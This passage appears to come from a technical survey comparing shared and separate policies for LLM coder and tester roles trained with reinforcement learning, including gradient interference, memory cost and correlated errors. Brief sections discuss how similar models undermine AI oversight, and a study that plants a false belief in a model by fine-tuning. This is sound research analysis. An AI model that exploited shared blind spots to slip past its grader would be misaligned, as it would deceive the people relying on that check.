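|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 16.7 | 13.3 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| AIME25 | 16.7 | 18.3 | 35.2 | 40.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 39.6 | 35.2 | 56.8 | 56.6 |

The AT-GRPO paper attributes the difference between code and mathematics to how much the roles overlap. A coder and a tester do distinct jobs, so each benefits from specialising. In mathematics, the reasoner and the tool-user both reason about the same problem, so the tool-user can learn from the reasoner's examples.

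The OlympiadBench result at 1.7B supports this explanation. Training a shared policy raised the workflow's score from 35.9% to 39.6%, while training separate policies lowered it slightly. But the roles overlap just as much at 8B, where the shared policy's advantage disappears on OlympiadBench and the separate policies lead on both AIME sets. Overlap can't be the whole explanation unless a larger model benefits less from sharing examples, which Zhao and colleagues don't test.

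AIME offers little evidence either way because each year has only 30 problems. The shared policy leads by about one problem on AIME24 at 1.7B and trails by about two at 8B.

The explanation is plausible for code. In the CURE ablation, training a model only as a coder didn't make its tests more accurate, which suggests that the two jobs require partly different skills. Training one role at a time and measuring the change in the other would test the explanation directly. If overlap explains the results, training the reasoner should help the tool-user more than training the coder helps the tester. Shared weights could also learn more slowly because updates for one role interfere with those for the other.

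### Swapping the trained policies

Zhao and colleagues tested how far separate policies specialise by swapping them after training on path planning, not code. One role writes a Python program that prints a list of moves across a grid, and the other checks the list and decides on the final moves. Two separately trained 1.7B policies succeeded 96.0% of the time in their own roles and 6.0% after the swap, compared with 10.0% for the untrained workflow.

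The policies had clearly become unsuited to each other's roles. But the two prompts also require different response formats, one a program and the other a list of moves. A policy that has only written programs may keep writing them when asked for moves, and fail even if it could plan the route. The experiment doesn't distinguish this kind of failure from a loss of skill.

The swap does not show that the task needs separate policies either, since a single shared policy also scored 96.0% on path planning at 1.7B. The shared policy had learned to follow both prompts, while training did not reward the separate policies for retaining any ability in the other role.

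Training the roles together mattered far more than separating their weights. When Zhao and colleagues trained the two roles in isolation and then combined them, the success rate was only 16.0%. They don't report this experiment or the swap for code, where the roles and their feedback are different.

### The comparison with CURE

Zhao and colleagues also applied their workflow to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one of CURE's base models. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

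| Method | CodeContests | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| One program, untrained | 22.8 | 26.9 |
| One program, after CURE | 25.9 | 31.2 |
| Workflow, untrained | 30.3 | 30.4 |
| Workflow, after AT-GRPO | 34.2 | 35.3 |

The trained workflow beats CURE by 8.3 points on CodeContests and 4.1 on LiveCodeBench. But the CURE scores are for a single program with no chance to revise it, while the workflow allows up to four turns. Even without training, the workflow beats CURE on CodeContests. AT-GRPO then adds 3.9 and 4.9 points to the workflow's scores, compared with the 3.1 and 4.3 points that CURE adds to a single program. (The CURE paper gives a lower starting score on CodeContests, 21.2%, which would make CURE's gain 4.7 points.)

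CURE does better when it uses its generated tests to choose among programs. With 16 programs and 16 tests per task, the 7B CURE model scored 34.1% on CodeContests, as good as the AT-GRPO workflow, and 42.7% on LiveCodeBench, better than the workflow. This comparison isn't equal either, because CURE uses 32 responses per task and the workflow uses at most eight. A fairer comparison would run the CURE model in the workflow's loop.

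The comparison also helps little in choosing between one model and two, because Zhao and colleagues don't state whether the AT-GRPO workflow in this table uses a shared policy or separate ones.

### The cost of a second model

The main cost of separate policies is memory. Zhao and colleagues train with Adam, an optimizer that keeps two running statistics for each weight. In a common setup, each trainable weight takes up about 16 bytes:

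- 2 bytes for the weight in the low-precision form used for most calculations
- 2 bytes for its gradient, which tells the optimizer how to change it
- 4 bytes for a more precise copy of the weight
- 8 bytes for Adam's two statistics

An 8B model therefore needs about 128 GB of memory, and two need about 256 GB. Zhao and colleagues ran their experiments on eight H100 processors, which have 640 GB in total if they are the usual 80 GB version. That memory also has to hold intermediate results and the copies of the models that generate responses, so a second model takes up a substantial part of it.

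Adapters avoid most of this memory use because the base model stays frozen. It needs only the 2 bytes per weight used in calculations, with no stored gradients or optimizer statistics. An adapter represents the change to each weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices, whose shared inner dimension is called the rank. An example configuration in PettingLLMs uses a rank of 16. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, such an adapter has 16 × (4,096 + 4,096), or about 131,000 weights, compared with 16.8 million in the matrix itself. A rank-16 adapter for all the main matrices in Qwen3-8B has roughly 44 million weights.

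| Arrangement | Trainable weights | Memory for weights and optimizer |
|---|---|---|
| One 8B model for both roles | 8 billion | 128 GB |
| Two 8B models | 16 billion | 256 GB |
| One frozen 8B model with two adapters | 88 million | about 17 GB |

Separate policies don't double the amount of calculation, because the workflow produces the same number of responses either way and each response passes through one 8B model. Adding a second role and several turns does take longer. On four H100s, one training iteration for code took about 5 minutes with a lone coder and 10 minutes with the two-role workflow. Zhao and colleagues don't break these times down by shared and separate policies. Dividing the processors between two models could waste some time if one role's responses are much longer than the other's.

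A developer with enough memory for two models could instead train one larger model for both roles. Two 1.7B models have 3.4 billion weights in total, so comparing them with a shared model of about that size would show whether training separate models is the best use of the extra memory.

According to PettingLLMs' *Three-Level Agent Specialization*, the software can give each role its own prompt, adapter or full model, and can train all three versions with AT-GRPO. Zhao and colleagues report code results only for a shared policy and for separate full models. Adapters would need about a fifteenth of the memory of two 8B models, but these experiments don't show how much of the gain from separation adapters would keep.

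## How roles interfere when they share parameters

In the coder and tester workflow of Zhao and colleagues, separate policies outperformed a shared one by up to about 3 percentage points. One possible reason is interference, in which training on one role makes the shared weights worse, or slower to improve, at the other. Training on one role can also improve the other, which is called transfer. Comparing the two roles' gradients shows which to expect from a single update.

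### When one role's update helps or hurts the other

A role's gradient is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises that role's expected reward fastest. Suppose a model has only two weights, and the coder's gradient is (1, 0). Slightly increasing the first weight raises the coder's expected reward, while a small change to the second has essentially no effect on it. If the tester's gradient is (−0.5, 1), its expected reward rises when the first weight decreases slightly or the second increases slightly.

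For a small update, a role's gain is approximately the dot product of its gradient and the update, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. This example omits the learning rate because it scales every gain equally. With separate policies, each role follows its own gradient, (1, 0) for the coder and (-0.5, 1) for the tester, so the coder gains 1 and the tester gains 1.25. A shared policy adds the two gradients to get the joint step (0.5, 1). The coder then gains only 0.5 and the tester 0.75, because their gradients have opposite signs on the first weight. If the tester's gradient were (0.5, 1) instead, the joint step would be (1.5, 1), and both roles would gain more than they would separately.

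| Tester's gradient | Dot product with the coder's | Coder's gain, separate → shared | Tester's gain, separate → shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.5, 1) | −0.5 | 1 → 0.5 | 1.25 → 0.75 |
| (0.5, 1) | 0.5 | 1 → 1.5 | 1.25 → 1.75 |

Writing g_C and g_T for the two gradients, the coder's gain from a joint step is

g_C · (g_C + g_T) = |g_C|² + g_C · g_T

The first term is what the coder would gain alone, and the second is the effect of sharing. A negative dot product means interference and a positive one means transfer. The coder gets worse only if the second term is negative and larger in magnitude than the first, which is more likely when the tester's gradient is large. If the tester's gradient were (−2, 4), four times as long as in the first example, the coder would lose 1 instead of gaining 0.5.

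One role's large gradient can also slow the other role's learning even when the two gradients don't conflict. Suppose the coder's gradient is (1, 0), the tester's is (0, 3), and the training program shortens any update longer than 1 to length 1. A role's gain is roughly the dot product of its gradient and the update. Alone, the coder would gain 1 and the tester 3. Together, their gradient (1, 3) shrinks to about (0.32, 0.95), so the coder gains only 0.32 while the tester still gains 2.85. The optimizer Adam can have a similar effect on shared weights, because it divides each weight's gradient by that gradient's recent size, which depends mostly on the role with the larger gradient.

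Limits on step size also restrict transfer. For a fixed step length, no direction helps the coder more than its own gradient. But a training program has to estimate that gradient from a limited number of responses, and responses from a related role can make the estimate less noisy.

Researchers faced the same choice in multi-agent reinforcement learning before they trained language models this way. *Revisiting Parameter Sharing in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Terry, Grammel and colleagues, 2020) studied how one network can control several agents if its input includes a label for the agent, much as a prompt tells a shared policy which role to play. *Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing* (Christianos, Papoudakis and colleagues, 2021) found that the benefit of sharing depends heavily on the environment, and proposed sharing weights only among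 agents with similar abilities and goals. According to Zeng and colleagues, sharing makes better use of samples but can interfere with learning distinct roles.

### One adapter or several in 36 training runs

Zeng and colleagues tested this trade-off in language models. Their 36 runs cover every combination of three workflows, three sizes of Qwen3, two subjects (mathematics and code), and either one adapter for all roles or one for each type of role. The workflows are:

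- Generator and evaluator. The generator writes a solution, and the evaluator accepts it or returns it with a critique. The generator gets up to three attempts in mathematics and two in code.
- Voting. Three voters solve the problem independently, and an aggregator chooses or combines their answers.
- Planner and workers. A planner proposes an approach, three workers write solutions, and a synthesizer writes the final answer.

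Every role receives the same reward, which is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. For code, a correct answer must pass all of the problem's hidden tests. The generator and evaluator most resemble a coder and a unit tester, but the evaluator can only read the solution, not run it.

The table gives the percentage of problems solved at each run's best checkpoint within the first 300 training steps. The last column compares code runs over an equal number of steps.

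| Workflow and size | Mathematics, shared | Mathematics, separate | Code, shared | Code, separate | Code, lead of separate over equal steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator and evaluator, 0.6B | 29.5 | 39.5 | 13.2 | 15.3 | 3.0 |
| Generator and evaluator, 1.7B | 50.5 | 57.6 | 16.2 | 22.7 | 6.5 |
| Generator and evaluator, 4B | 65.8 | 75.2 | 38.1 | 30.3 | −1.8 |
| Voting, 0.6B | 28.3 | 28.5 | 11.7 | 13.1 | 1.4 |
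| Voting, 1.7B | 46.5 | 50.9 | 16.7 | 18.9 | 1.7 |
| Voting, 4B | 59.4 | 68.1 | 29.7 | 32.2 | 0.6 |
| Planner and workers, 0.6B | 31.6 | 36.0 | 14.6 | 15.9 | 0.7 |
| Planner and workers, 1.7B | 52.3 | 55.5 | 19.0 | 21.8 | 2.0 |
| Planner and workers, 4B | 69.6 | 67.9 | 31.3 | 33.6 | 2.5 |

Separate adapters reached a higher peak in 16 of the 18 pairs and learned faster in nearly all of them. But Zeng and colleagues treat differences below about 2 points as ties, and at least four of the 18 differences are that small.

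Comparing peaks can also be misleading because the runs stopped at different times. The shared 4B generator and evaluator had a peak code score 7.8 points higher than the separate ones, but the separate run ended before the shared run reached its peak. Up to the last step both runs completed, the shared policy led by only 1.8 points, which could easily be chance. Over equal numbers of steps, separate adapters lead clearly on code only for the generator and evaluator at the two smaller model sizes.

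Zeng and colleagues trained each combination once, so they can't measure how much the results vary between runs. They chose each run's best checkpoint on the same problems they used to score it. Each adapter has rank 64, so the separate arrangement has two or three times as many trainable weights as the shared one. They also did not equalize computation or the number of generated tokens. They trained adapters rather than full models, so the results may not carry over to arrangements such as the two 8B models of Zhao and colleagues.

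### Training a single solver is often as good

Zeng and colleagues also trained one adapter only to solve problems, then used it in every role of each workflow. This adapter matched or beat the trained voting and planner workflows, whether their adapters were shared or separate. Only the generator-evaluator workflow with separate adapters did better, on mathematics at all three model sizes and on code at the two smaller ones.

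On code, the solver scored 11.3%, 19.6% and 39.3% at the three sizes when used as both generator and evaluator. The separately trained roles scored 15.3%, 22.7% and 30.3%. At 4B, the solver's 39.3% also beat the shared policy's 38.1%, even though the shared policy was trained in both roles. A comparison of one model with two should therefore include a model trained only as a coder and used in both roles. Otherwise, a gain from separating the roles may only make up for a loss caused by training them together.

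In mathematics, the evaluator mostly learned to detect when a solution had hit the length limit before finishing, rather than to find errors. At the last checkpoint examined, the separately trained 1.7B evaluator rejected 683 of 756 unfinished wrong attempts but only 2 of 99 finished wrong ones. A unit tester, by contrast, has to find mistakes in programs that look complete.

Zeng and colleagues then replaced the evaluators with a fixed rule that retried every unfinished attempt. The separately trained generators still beat the shared ones by 7.7, 9.8 and 9.4 points at the three sizes, on average about the same advantage as with their trained evaluators. Most of the advantage of separate adapters therefore came from the generator, the role that corresponds to the coder.

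### Short responses can dominate the shared gradient

Zeng and colleagues trace much of the slow learning on mathematics to how the training program averages the loss, first over the tokens of each response and then over all the responses. Each token in a 100-token response therefore counts 20 times as much as a token in a 2,000-token response.

Even when every response has equal weight, short responses produce larger gradients than long ones, probably because the gradients of a long response's tokens point in many directions and partly cancel when averaged. In voting, the aggregator writes one short response for every three long solutions from the voters. It supplied 76–90% of the gradient in the 1.7B mathematics run, compared with the 25% it would supply if every response contributed equally.

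The table compares the measured gradient share of the role that makes the final decision (the aggregator or the evaluator) with an equal share. Lengths are average token counts, and shares compare the norms of the roles' gradients.

| Run with a shared adapter | Length, deciding role | Length, solving role | Equal share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting, 1.7B, mathematics | 163 | 2,241 | 25% | 76–90% |
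| Voting, 4B, mathematics | 289 | 1,795 | 25% | 91–96% |
| Generator and evaluator, 1.7B, mathematics | 1,080 | 3,331 | 50% | 79–95% |
| Voting, 1.7B, code | 832 | 875 | 25% | 15–33% |
| Generator and evaluator, 0.6B, code | 873 | 1,300 | 50% | 52–62% |

On mathematics, averaging the loss over all tokens together reduced the deciding role's share to about equal or less. On code, the two roles' responses were closer in length and the shares were already nearly equal. Length isn't the only factor, though, because the aggregator's share was larger at 4B than at 1.7B even though the difference in length was smaller.

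The same measurements allow a rough check for conflict. Zeng and colleagues report the length of each role's gradient and how far it points along the joint gradient. In the voting runs and the generator and evaluator runs, these figures are consistent with two almost perpendicular gradients, so neither role directly helped or hurt the other much. This is an inference from their published figures, not a result they report. Estimated gradients are also very noisy, and noise in a space with millions of dimensions is nearly perpendicular to almost everything, so it could hide a small amount of transfer or conflict.

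If the gradients were nearly perpendicular, the voters probably learned slowly for the same reason as the coder in the capped example. Most of the gradient came from the aggregator. The steps weren't too small, since in most pairs the shared adapter moved farther per training step than the separate adapters.

### Giving longer responses more weight

To test this explanation, Zeng and colleagues retrained the shared 1.7B voting policy on mathematics. This time they multiplied each response's loss by the average response length for its role, divided by the average length overall. With the lengths in the table, an aggregator response would count about 0.09 times as much as before and a voter response about 1.3 times as much.

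The reweighted policy learned about twice as fast as the original shared policy, taking 136 training steps instead of 281 to achieve 90% of the gain that both reached. Separate adapters took 109 steps in their own comparison with the shared policy. The reweighted policy peaked at 49.2%, close to the separate adapters' 50.9%.

Reweighting closed 56% of the gap between the shared and separate voters early in training and 43% at the peak. The rest of the gap has some other cause. Zeng and colleagues tested reweighting in only one workflow, at one size and on one subject.

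Gradient shares also make it hard to explain the result from the setup most like a coder and tester. In the 0.6B generator and evaluator run on code, the shares were nearly equal, but separate adapters still led by 3 points over equal steps. The two roles may have conflicted in ways the measurements didn't detect. The separate adapters also had twice as many trainable weights, and together they took slightly more optimizer steps than the shared adapter.

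### Why separate adapters can decline later

Faster learning had a drawback in some of the mathematics runs. The table shows the percentage of mathematics problems that four versions of the 1.7B voting workflow solved after different numbers of training steps.

| Version | Step 100 | Step 190 | Step 300 | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared adapter | 34.9 | 41.1 | 46.5 | 48.6 at step 400 |
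| Shared adapter, reweighted by length | 39.9 | 49.2 | 34.7 | 49.2 at step 190 |
| Separate adapters | 42.9 | 50.9 | 40.7 | 50.9 at step 190 |
| Separate adapters, merged optimizer steps | 41.9 | 51.1 | 54.2 | 60.9 at step 470 |

The separate adapters led the ordinary shared one by 9.8 points at step 190 but trailed it by 5.8 points by step 300, so whether separation helped depends on when the comparison stops.

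Zeng and colleagues link the decline to the number of updates, or optimizer steps, that the voters' adapter receives. In each training step, the workflow attempts 64 problems eight times each, which produces 512 responses from the aggregator and 1,536 from the three voters. An adapter receives one optimizer step for every 512 responses, so the aggregator's adapter receives one per training step and the voters' adapter receives three.

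As training continued, the voters' choice of each next token became much more random, and more of their responses hit the length limit. Their accuracy fell on the training problems too, so the model hadn't simply memorized them. All the voting and planner runs with separate adapters at 1.7B and 4B declined this way on mathematics, but none of the code runs showed a clear decline.

As a remedy, Zeng and colleagues combined the voters' 1,536 responses into one larger update. This hardly changed the early learning speed, and accuracy kept rising well past step 190. They claim only that merging the steps delays the decline, because the run ended at step 500 and accuracy might have fallen later. *Dr. MAS* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), another system trained with both shared and separate models, already avoids the imbalance. According to Zeng and colleagues, its software adjusts the size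 of each update so that every model takes the same number of optimizer steps.

The number of optimizer steps doesn't fully explain the decline. The shared adapter took four per training step, one for each set of 512 responses, yet stayed near its peak until reweighting gave the voters more influence. Interaction between roles isn't necessary for a decline either, since voters trained alone, without an aggregator, also declined. It's plausible that voters become unstable when they receive many strong updates, and that the aggregator's dominance had protected the shared policy by slowing the voters down.

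The best version uses separate adapters with merged steps, but no run combines a shared adapter with both length reweighting and merged steps. Such a run might keep the fast learning without the decline, and it would show how much of the remaining advantage comes from separate weights.

### What unequal lengths may mean for a coder and a tester

A coder and a tester often write responses of very different lengths. If a shared policy trains on both in one batch and averages the loss within each response, the role with shorter responses could dominate training. This is an inference from the voting results, since Zeng and colleagues didn't train a unit tester.

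The tester won't always write the shorter responses. A tester that writes only an input and an output needs few tokens, while a coder may reason at length before writing its program. But a tester that works out the expected output by hand, as in CURE, may write the longer responses. In that case, the coder could have the larger gradient and the tester could learn slowly.

Unequal gradients may explain part of the lead that separate policies have in AT-GRPO, where a shared policy learns from both roles in one batch. Measuring each role's gradient would show whether the imbalance exists, and retraining the shared policy with length reweighting would show whether it affects performance. CURE is less prone to this problem because it updates the model on programs and tests separately, so a large gradient from the tests can't dominate the update on programs. The two updates may still partly reverse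 each other.

The number of responses each role trains on matters too. Code-A1's tester writes 64 test suites for a task but trains on eight of them. If it trained on all 64, and each update used a fixed number of responses, it would take eight times as many optimizer steps as the coder. It might then learn quickly at first and become unstable later, as the voters did.

One workflow in *UnityMAS-O* is closer to this case. Different roles plan, write, verify and reflect on code for up to three rounds, with executable tests. The paper describes training with shared parameters as competitive. However, its main comparison is between the same workflow before and after training, which shows that training helps but not whether the roles should share weights.

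### A searcher and a generator that diverge over time

In *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training*, a shared policy performs better at first, but separate adapters overtake it. A searcher looks up Wikipedia passages, and a generator answers a question from them or abstains if they don't contain enough information. The searcher earns a reward when the passages are sufficient and the generator doesn't abstain. The generator earns a reward for answering correctly when the passages are sufficient and for abstaining when they aren't.

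This comparison is better matched in one respect, because both setups have the same total number of trainable weights. The shared policy uses one adapter of rank 64, and the separate policies use two of rank 32. The table gives the average percentage of answers that exactly match the reference on seven question-answering benchmarks.

| Base model | Shared adapter | Separate adapters | Shared model, all weights trained |
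|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 38.5 | 39.8 | 42.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.2 | 46.6 | 47.2 |

Separate adapters did better than a shared one on six of the seven benchmarks with each base model. During training of the 8B model, the shared adapter led slightly at first, but the separate adapters passed it and kept extending their lead. The study suggests that the roles initially learn from each other and later need to specialize. If so, the dot product of the roles' gradients would start positive and become negative as the roles exhaust the improvements they have in common.

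The learning rates may also explain the early lead. For the 8B model, the shared adapter and the separate generator both trained at a rate of 10⁻⁵, but the separate searcher trained at 2 × 10⁻⁶, a fifth of that, because the rates were tuned for stability. The shared policy may have started faster simply because its searcher took larger steps. Measuring the dot product at several points in training would distinguish this effect from transfer.

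Replacing one adapter with two added 1.3 points for the 7B model and 1.4 for the 8B model. Training all the weights of a single shared model, again with a different learning rate, raised scores more, by 3.8 and 2.0 points over the shared adapter (last column of the table). The study leaves fully trained separate models for future work, so it doesn't show whether separation would still help once each role can change every weight.

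## Whether separate models make different mistakes

Separate weights can help each role learn, but they don't necessarily make the tester better at catching the coder's mistakes. The tester catches only the mistakes it doesn't share with the coder, and two models with separate weights can still make many of the same ones.

### Why a coder and a tester err alike

At least five things can lead both roles to the same mistake:

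- The same current weights. A model that forgets about negative numbers when it writes code for the product task will probably forget them when it writes tests.
- The same starting checkpoint. Two models that began as identical copies keep any oversight that later training didn't correct.
- Similar training data. Models from different companies read many of the same web pages, books and public programs.
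- An ambiguous task. In the duplicates task, for example, two capable models may both assume that order doesn't matter.
- Adaptation to each other. Training rewards the coder for whatever the tester accepts, so a bug that the tester never looks for can survive or spread.

The table shows what happens to each source of common error under the five arrangements of roles and models.

| Arrangement | Current weights | Starting checkpoint | Training data | Ambiguous task | Adaptation |
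|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One policy with two prompts | same | same | same | remains | remains |
| One frozen base with an adapter per role | mostly the same | same | mostly the same | remains | may weaken |
| Two models from one checkpoint | different | same | mostly the same | remains | may weaken |
| Two models of different families | different | different | overlapping | remains | may weaken |
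| Separate tester, trained and then frozen | different | depends on the tester | depends on the tester | remains | only the coder adapts |

Using two models from one checkpoint therefore removes only the first source and perhaps part of the last. Whether adaptation weakens depends mostly on the rewards. Rewarding a tester more for catching bugs trains it to follow the coder's mistakes, while rewarding it only for valid tests does not. Resolving an ambiguous task takes outside information, such as a reference solution or ground-truth tests, regardless of which models are used.

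### Twenty-seven programs that failed together

Software engineers faced the same problem decades before language models. In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program from one specification, and the system uses the majority output. The method works best if the programs fail independently, because then most of them are rarely wrong at the same time.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven programmers at two universities worked separately from the same specification, each writing a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson ran all 27 versions on one million inputs. Each version was very reliable, but two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, far more than independence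 would predict. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis of independence at the 99% confidence level.

Supporters of N-version programming objected to the experiment partly because its programmers were students who had not followed a method designed to keep versions different. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson responded that some critics had misdescribed their work. They had limited their conclusion to the one problem they studied and had not claimed that extra versions were useless. According to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), later work by Hatton found that several versions can improve reliability even when their failures are not independent.

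*Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) examines the bugs behind the joint failures. Some programmers had made equivalent logical errors, while others had made different errors that caused failures on the same difficult inputs.

This distinction matters when the tester supplies expected outputs. Suppose the coder's program returns 2 for the list −10, −9, 1, 2, where the right answer is 90. If the tester wrongly expects 20, the program still fails the test. It would pass only if the tester also expected 2.

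### Hard tasks make independent programs fail together

Eckhardt and Lee, in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors* (1985), showed that programs can fail together even if their authors never influence each other. Let θ be the difficulty of a task, meaning the probability that a newly written program fails on it. Two independently written programs both fail on that task with probability θ². Averaging over all tasks gives

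P(both fail) = mean(θ²) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

Independence across tasks would give only the first term. The second term is zero only if every task is equally difficult.

Suppose programs fail with probability 0.8 on the hardest 10% of tasks and 0.02 on the other 90%. The average failure rate is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 9.8%, so if failures were independent, two programs would both fail on about 1.0% of tasks. They actually both fail on 0.1 × 0.8² + 0.9 × 0.02² = 6.4% of tasks, and almost all of these are hard tasks.

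Littlewood and Miller, in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software* (1989), extended the formula to programs written by different methods, A and B:

P(both fail) = (mean of θ_A) × (mean of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

The covariance is positive if the two methods tend to struggle with the same tasks. It is negative if each tends to succeed where the other fails, and the pair then does better than independence predicts. Suppose each method fails at the rates above, but the hard 10% of tasks may differ between methods:

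| Overlap between the hard tasks | Both fail |
|---|---|
| All the same | 6.4% |
| Half the same | 3.4% |
| None the same | 0.35% |
| Prediction under independence | 1.0% |

Each method has the same average failure rate in every row, so the average can't show whether two methods complement each other.

The same reasoning applies to a coder and a tester. Let θ_C be the probability that the coder gets a task wrong, and θ_T the probability that the tests then accept the wrong program. The share of tasks that end with an accepted wrong program is the mean of θ_C × θ_T over all tasks. Writing code and writing tests are different, so even a single model may find different tasks hard in each role. Using separate models helps with shared mistakes only if it makes the tester relatively better on the tasks where the coder is weak.

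### When agreement turns a vote against the correct program

Shared mistakes can also make generated tests choose the wrong program. In the CURE analysis, adding tests favours the correct program only if μ is positive, where

μ = p_u(1 − p_01) − (1 − p_u)p_00

Suppose 40% of the generated tests are correct (p_u = 0.4), and a wrong program passes 30% of them (p_01 = 0.3). If the program passes only 10% of the wrong tests (p_00 = 0.1), μ is 0.28 − 0.06 = 0.22. If the tester shares the coder's misreading, the wrong program may pass 60% of the wrong tests. That lowers μ to 0.28 − 0.36 = −0.08, and adding tests then makes the wrong program more likely to outscore a correct one.

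Test accuracy is 40% in both cases. The wrong program wins the vote once it passes more than about 47% of the wrong tests. So a tester's accuracy alone can't show whether its mistakes are compatible with the coder's.

The CURE paper by Wang and colleagues says that wrong tests rarely favour wrong programs, but that exceptions can occur when test accuracy is low, the task is ambiguous or the output is binary. If the answer can only be yes or no, a wrong program and a wrong test for the same input always agree, whereas they can be wrong in many different ways if the answer is a long list.

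### How often language models choose the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used answers from two public leaderboards to measure how often pairs of models gave the same answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | If wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
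| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |

The figures show that models don't make independent mistakes, despite two limitations in the comparison. Random guessing is a weak baseline because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. And when the answer key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer are counted as sharing an error.

Kim and colleagues estimated that, on HuggingFace, agreement on wrong answers was 6.6 percentage points higher when two models came from the same company and 7.6 points higher when they shared a base architecture. On Helm, the same-company effect was only 2.2 points. These effects are small compared with the overall level of agreement, so choosing a tester from another company may remove only a small part of it.

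More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and architecture. On Helm, agreement on wrong answers was about 5.5 points higher when one model in a pair was one standard deviation more accurate. A stronger tester makes fewer mistakes, but the ones it does make may overlap more with a strong coder's.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same pattern with a different measure of similarity. The measure subtracts the agreement expected from the two models' accuracies and divides by the largest possible excess:

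similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. They would agree on about 65% of questions if their errors were independent and evenly spread across the three wrong options. If they actually agree on 85%, their similarity is (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.57. The full measure uses the probabilities the models assign to the options, not just their final answers.

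Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers to grade other models. The grader usually overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. Similarly, a model that writes tests accepts a wrong program when its tests expect the program's wrong output. But programming tasks usually allow far more wrong answers than multiple-choice questions, so the agreement rates for programs may be quite different.

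### Easy tests and shared blind spots

In *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) directly measured how well model-written tests catch wrong code written by people. They collected 1,840 programming-competition problems, with an average of about 37 wrong human submissions each, and had three models write 50 tests per problem. They removed the invalid tests, and the remaining tests often caught less than 60% of the wrong submissions. The tests caught every wrong submission on fewer than 10% of the problems.

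The models' programs passed the models' own tests easily but did much worse on official tests. Ma and colleagues attribute this to blind spots that each model's code and tests share. But a weak test passes wrong programs from any source, so the gap could mean that the tests were easy. Testing each model's programs on another model's equally accurate tests would separate these explanations.

Ma and colleagues also found that mistakes in model-written programs clustered tightly, while human mistakes varied more. Test suites built mainly from model output missed human bugs much more often than model bugs. This supports their warning about narrow tests, but it doesn't show that models are unusually bad at catching their own kind of bug. If anything, it suggests that models' tests catch those bugs better than they catch human bugs.

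They also explain why writing many similar tests has limited value. If each test catches a bug with average probability p, and the tests' successes have an average correlation of ρ, then *n* tests are worth roughly n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. As *n* grows, the probability of catching the bug approaches approximately

1 − (1 − p)^(1/ρ)

If each test has a 10% chance of catching the bug (p = 0.1) and the correlation between tests is ρ = 0.2, even an unlimited number of tests is equivalent to only five independent ones and catches the bug about 41% of the time. With ρ = 0.05, the limit rises to about 88%. A second tester therefore helps more by writing tests that are less correlated with the first tester's than by simply adding more tests.

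### Seeing the code can spread the mistake

A tester can also copy a mistake from the program it reads. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) had each of five models write programs and then write tests for its own faulty ones. For each task they kept only the faulty program that failed the fewest reference tests. They excluded programs that failed more than half of those tests, so the bugs were fairly hard to find.

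The models caught about 25% of the faults when they saw only the task description, but about 14% when they wrote tests after the faulty code. In a direct comparison with separate sessions, adding the code to the task description lowered every model's detection rate by 9.1 to 18.2 percentage points. Asking the models to reason step by step first didn't remove the disadvantage.

Konstantinou and colleagues distinguish triggering a fault from detecting it. A test triggers a fault if its input makes the faulty program and the reference solution return different outputs. To detect the fault, the test must also expect the right output. Tests written from the task description alone often triggered the fewest faults but detected the most. This suggests models that saw the code found useful inputs but then expected the faulty program's output. In the notation of the CURE analysis, seeing the code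 probably raised p_00.

This seems to conflict with Code-A1, where letting the tester see the code improved training. However, Code-A1 uses a reference solution to correct the expected outputs, so a tester that copies the program's answer doesn't harm the coder's reward. Without a reference solution, hiding the code may be safer. Developers can also hide it when using a single model, by starting a new session to write the tests.

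### What different training can change

Two models from one checkpoint can still have different blind spots if their training differs in the right way. In *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026) fine-tuned the small model Qwen3-4B-Base to misread "at most *n*" as "less than *n*". The model then wrote its own tasks and a program for each. Chauhan and colleagues ran the programs to get the answers, then trained the model on its solutions that matched those answers.

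After three rounds, the model fine-tuned with a planted misreading gave the right answer on at most 3% of attempts in held-out tests of that misreading. Its programs contained the same mistake, so running them did not expose it. When the original model, which lacked the misreading, wrote the programs that supplied the answers, the rate rose to 23–58% across four runs. Both models came from the same checkpoint, so a shared origin didn't prevent the correction.

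But Chauhan and colleagues knew that the original model rarely made this mistake. An ordinary coder and tester start with the same mistakes, and training won't necessarily correct only the tester's. Chauhan and colleagues also planted a second misreading, which made the model count from zero when a task asked for the *k*-th smallest number. Even the original model made this mistake 5–8% of the time in some runs and 26–34% in others, where the tasks were worded differently.

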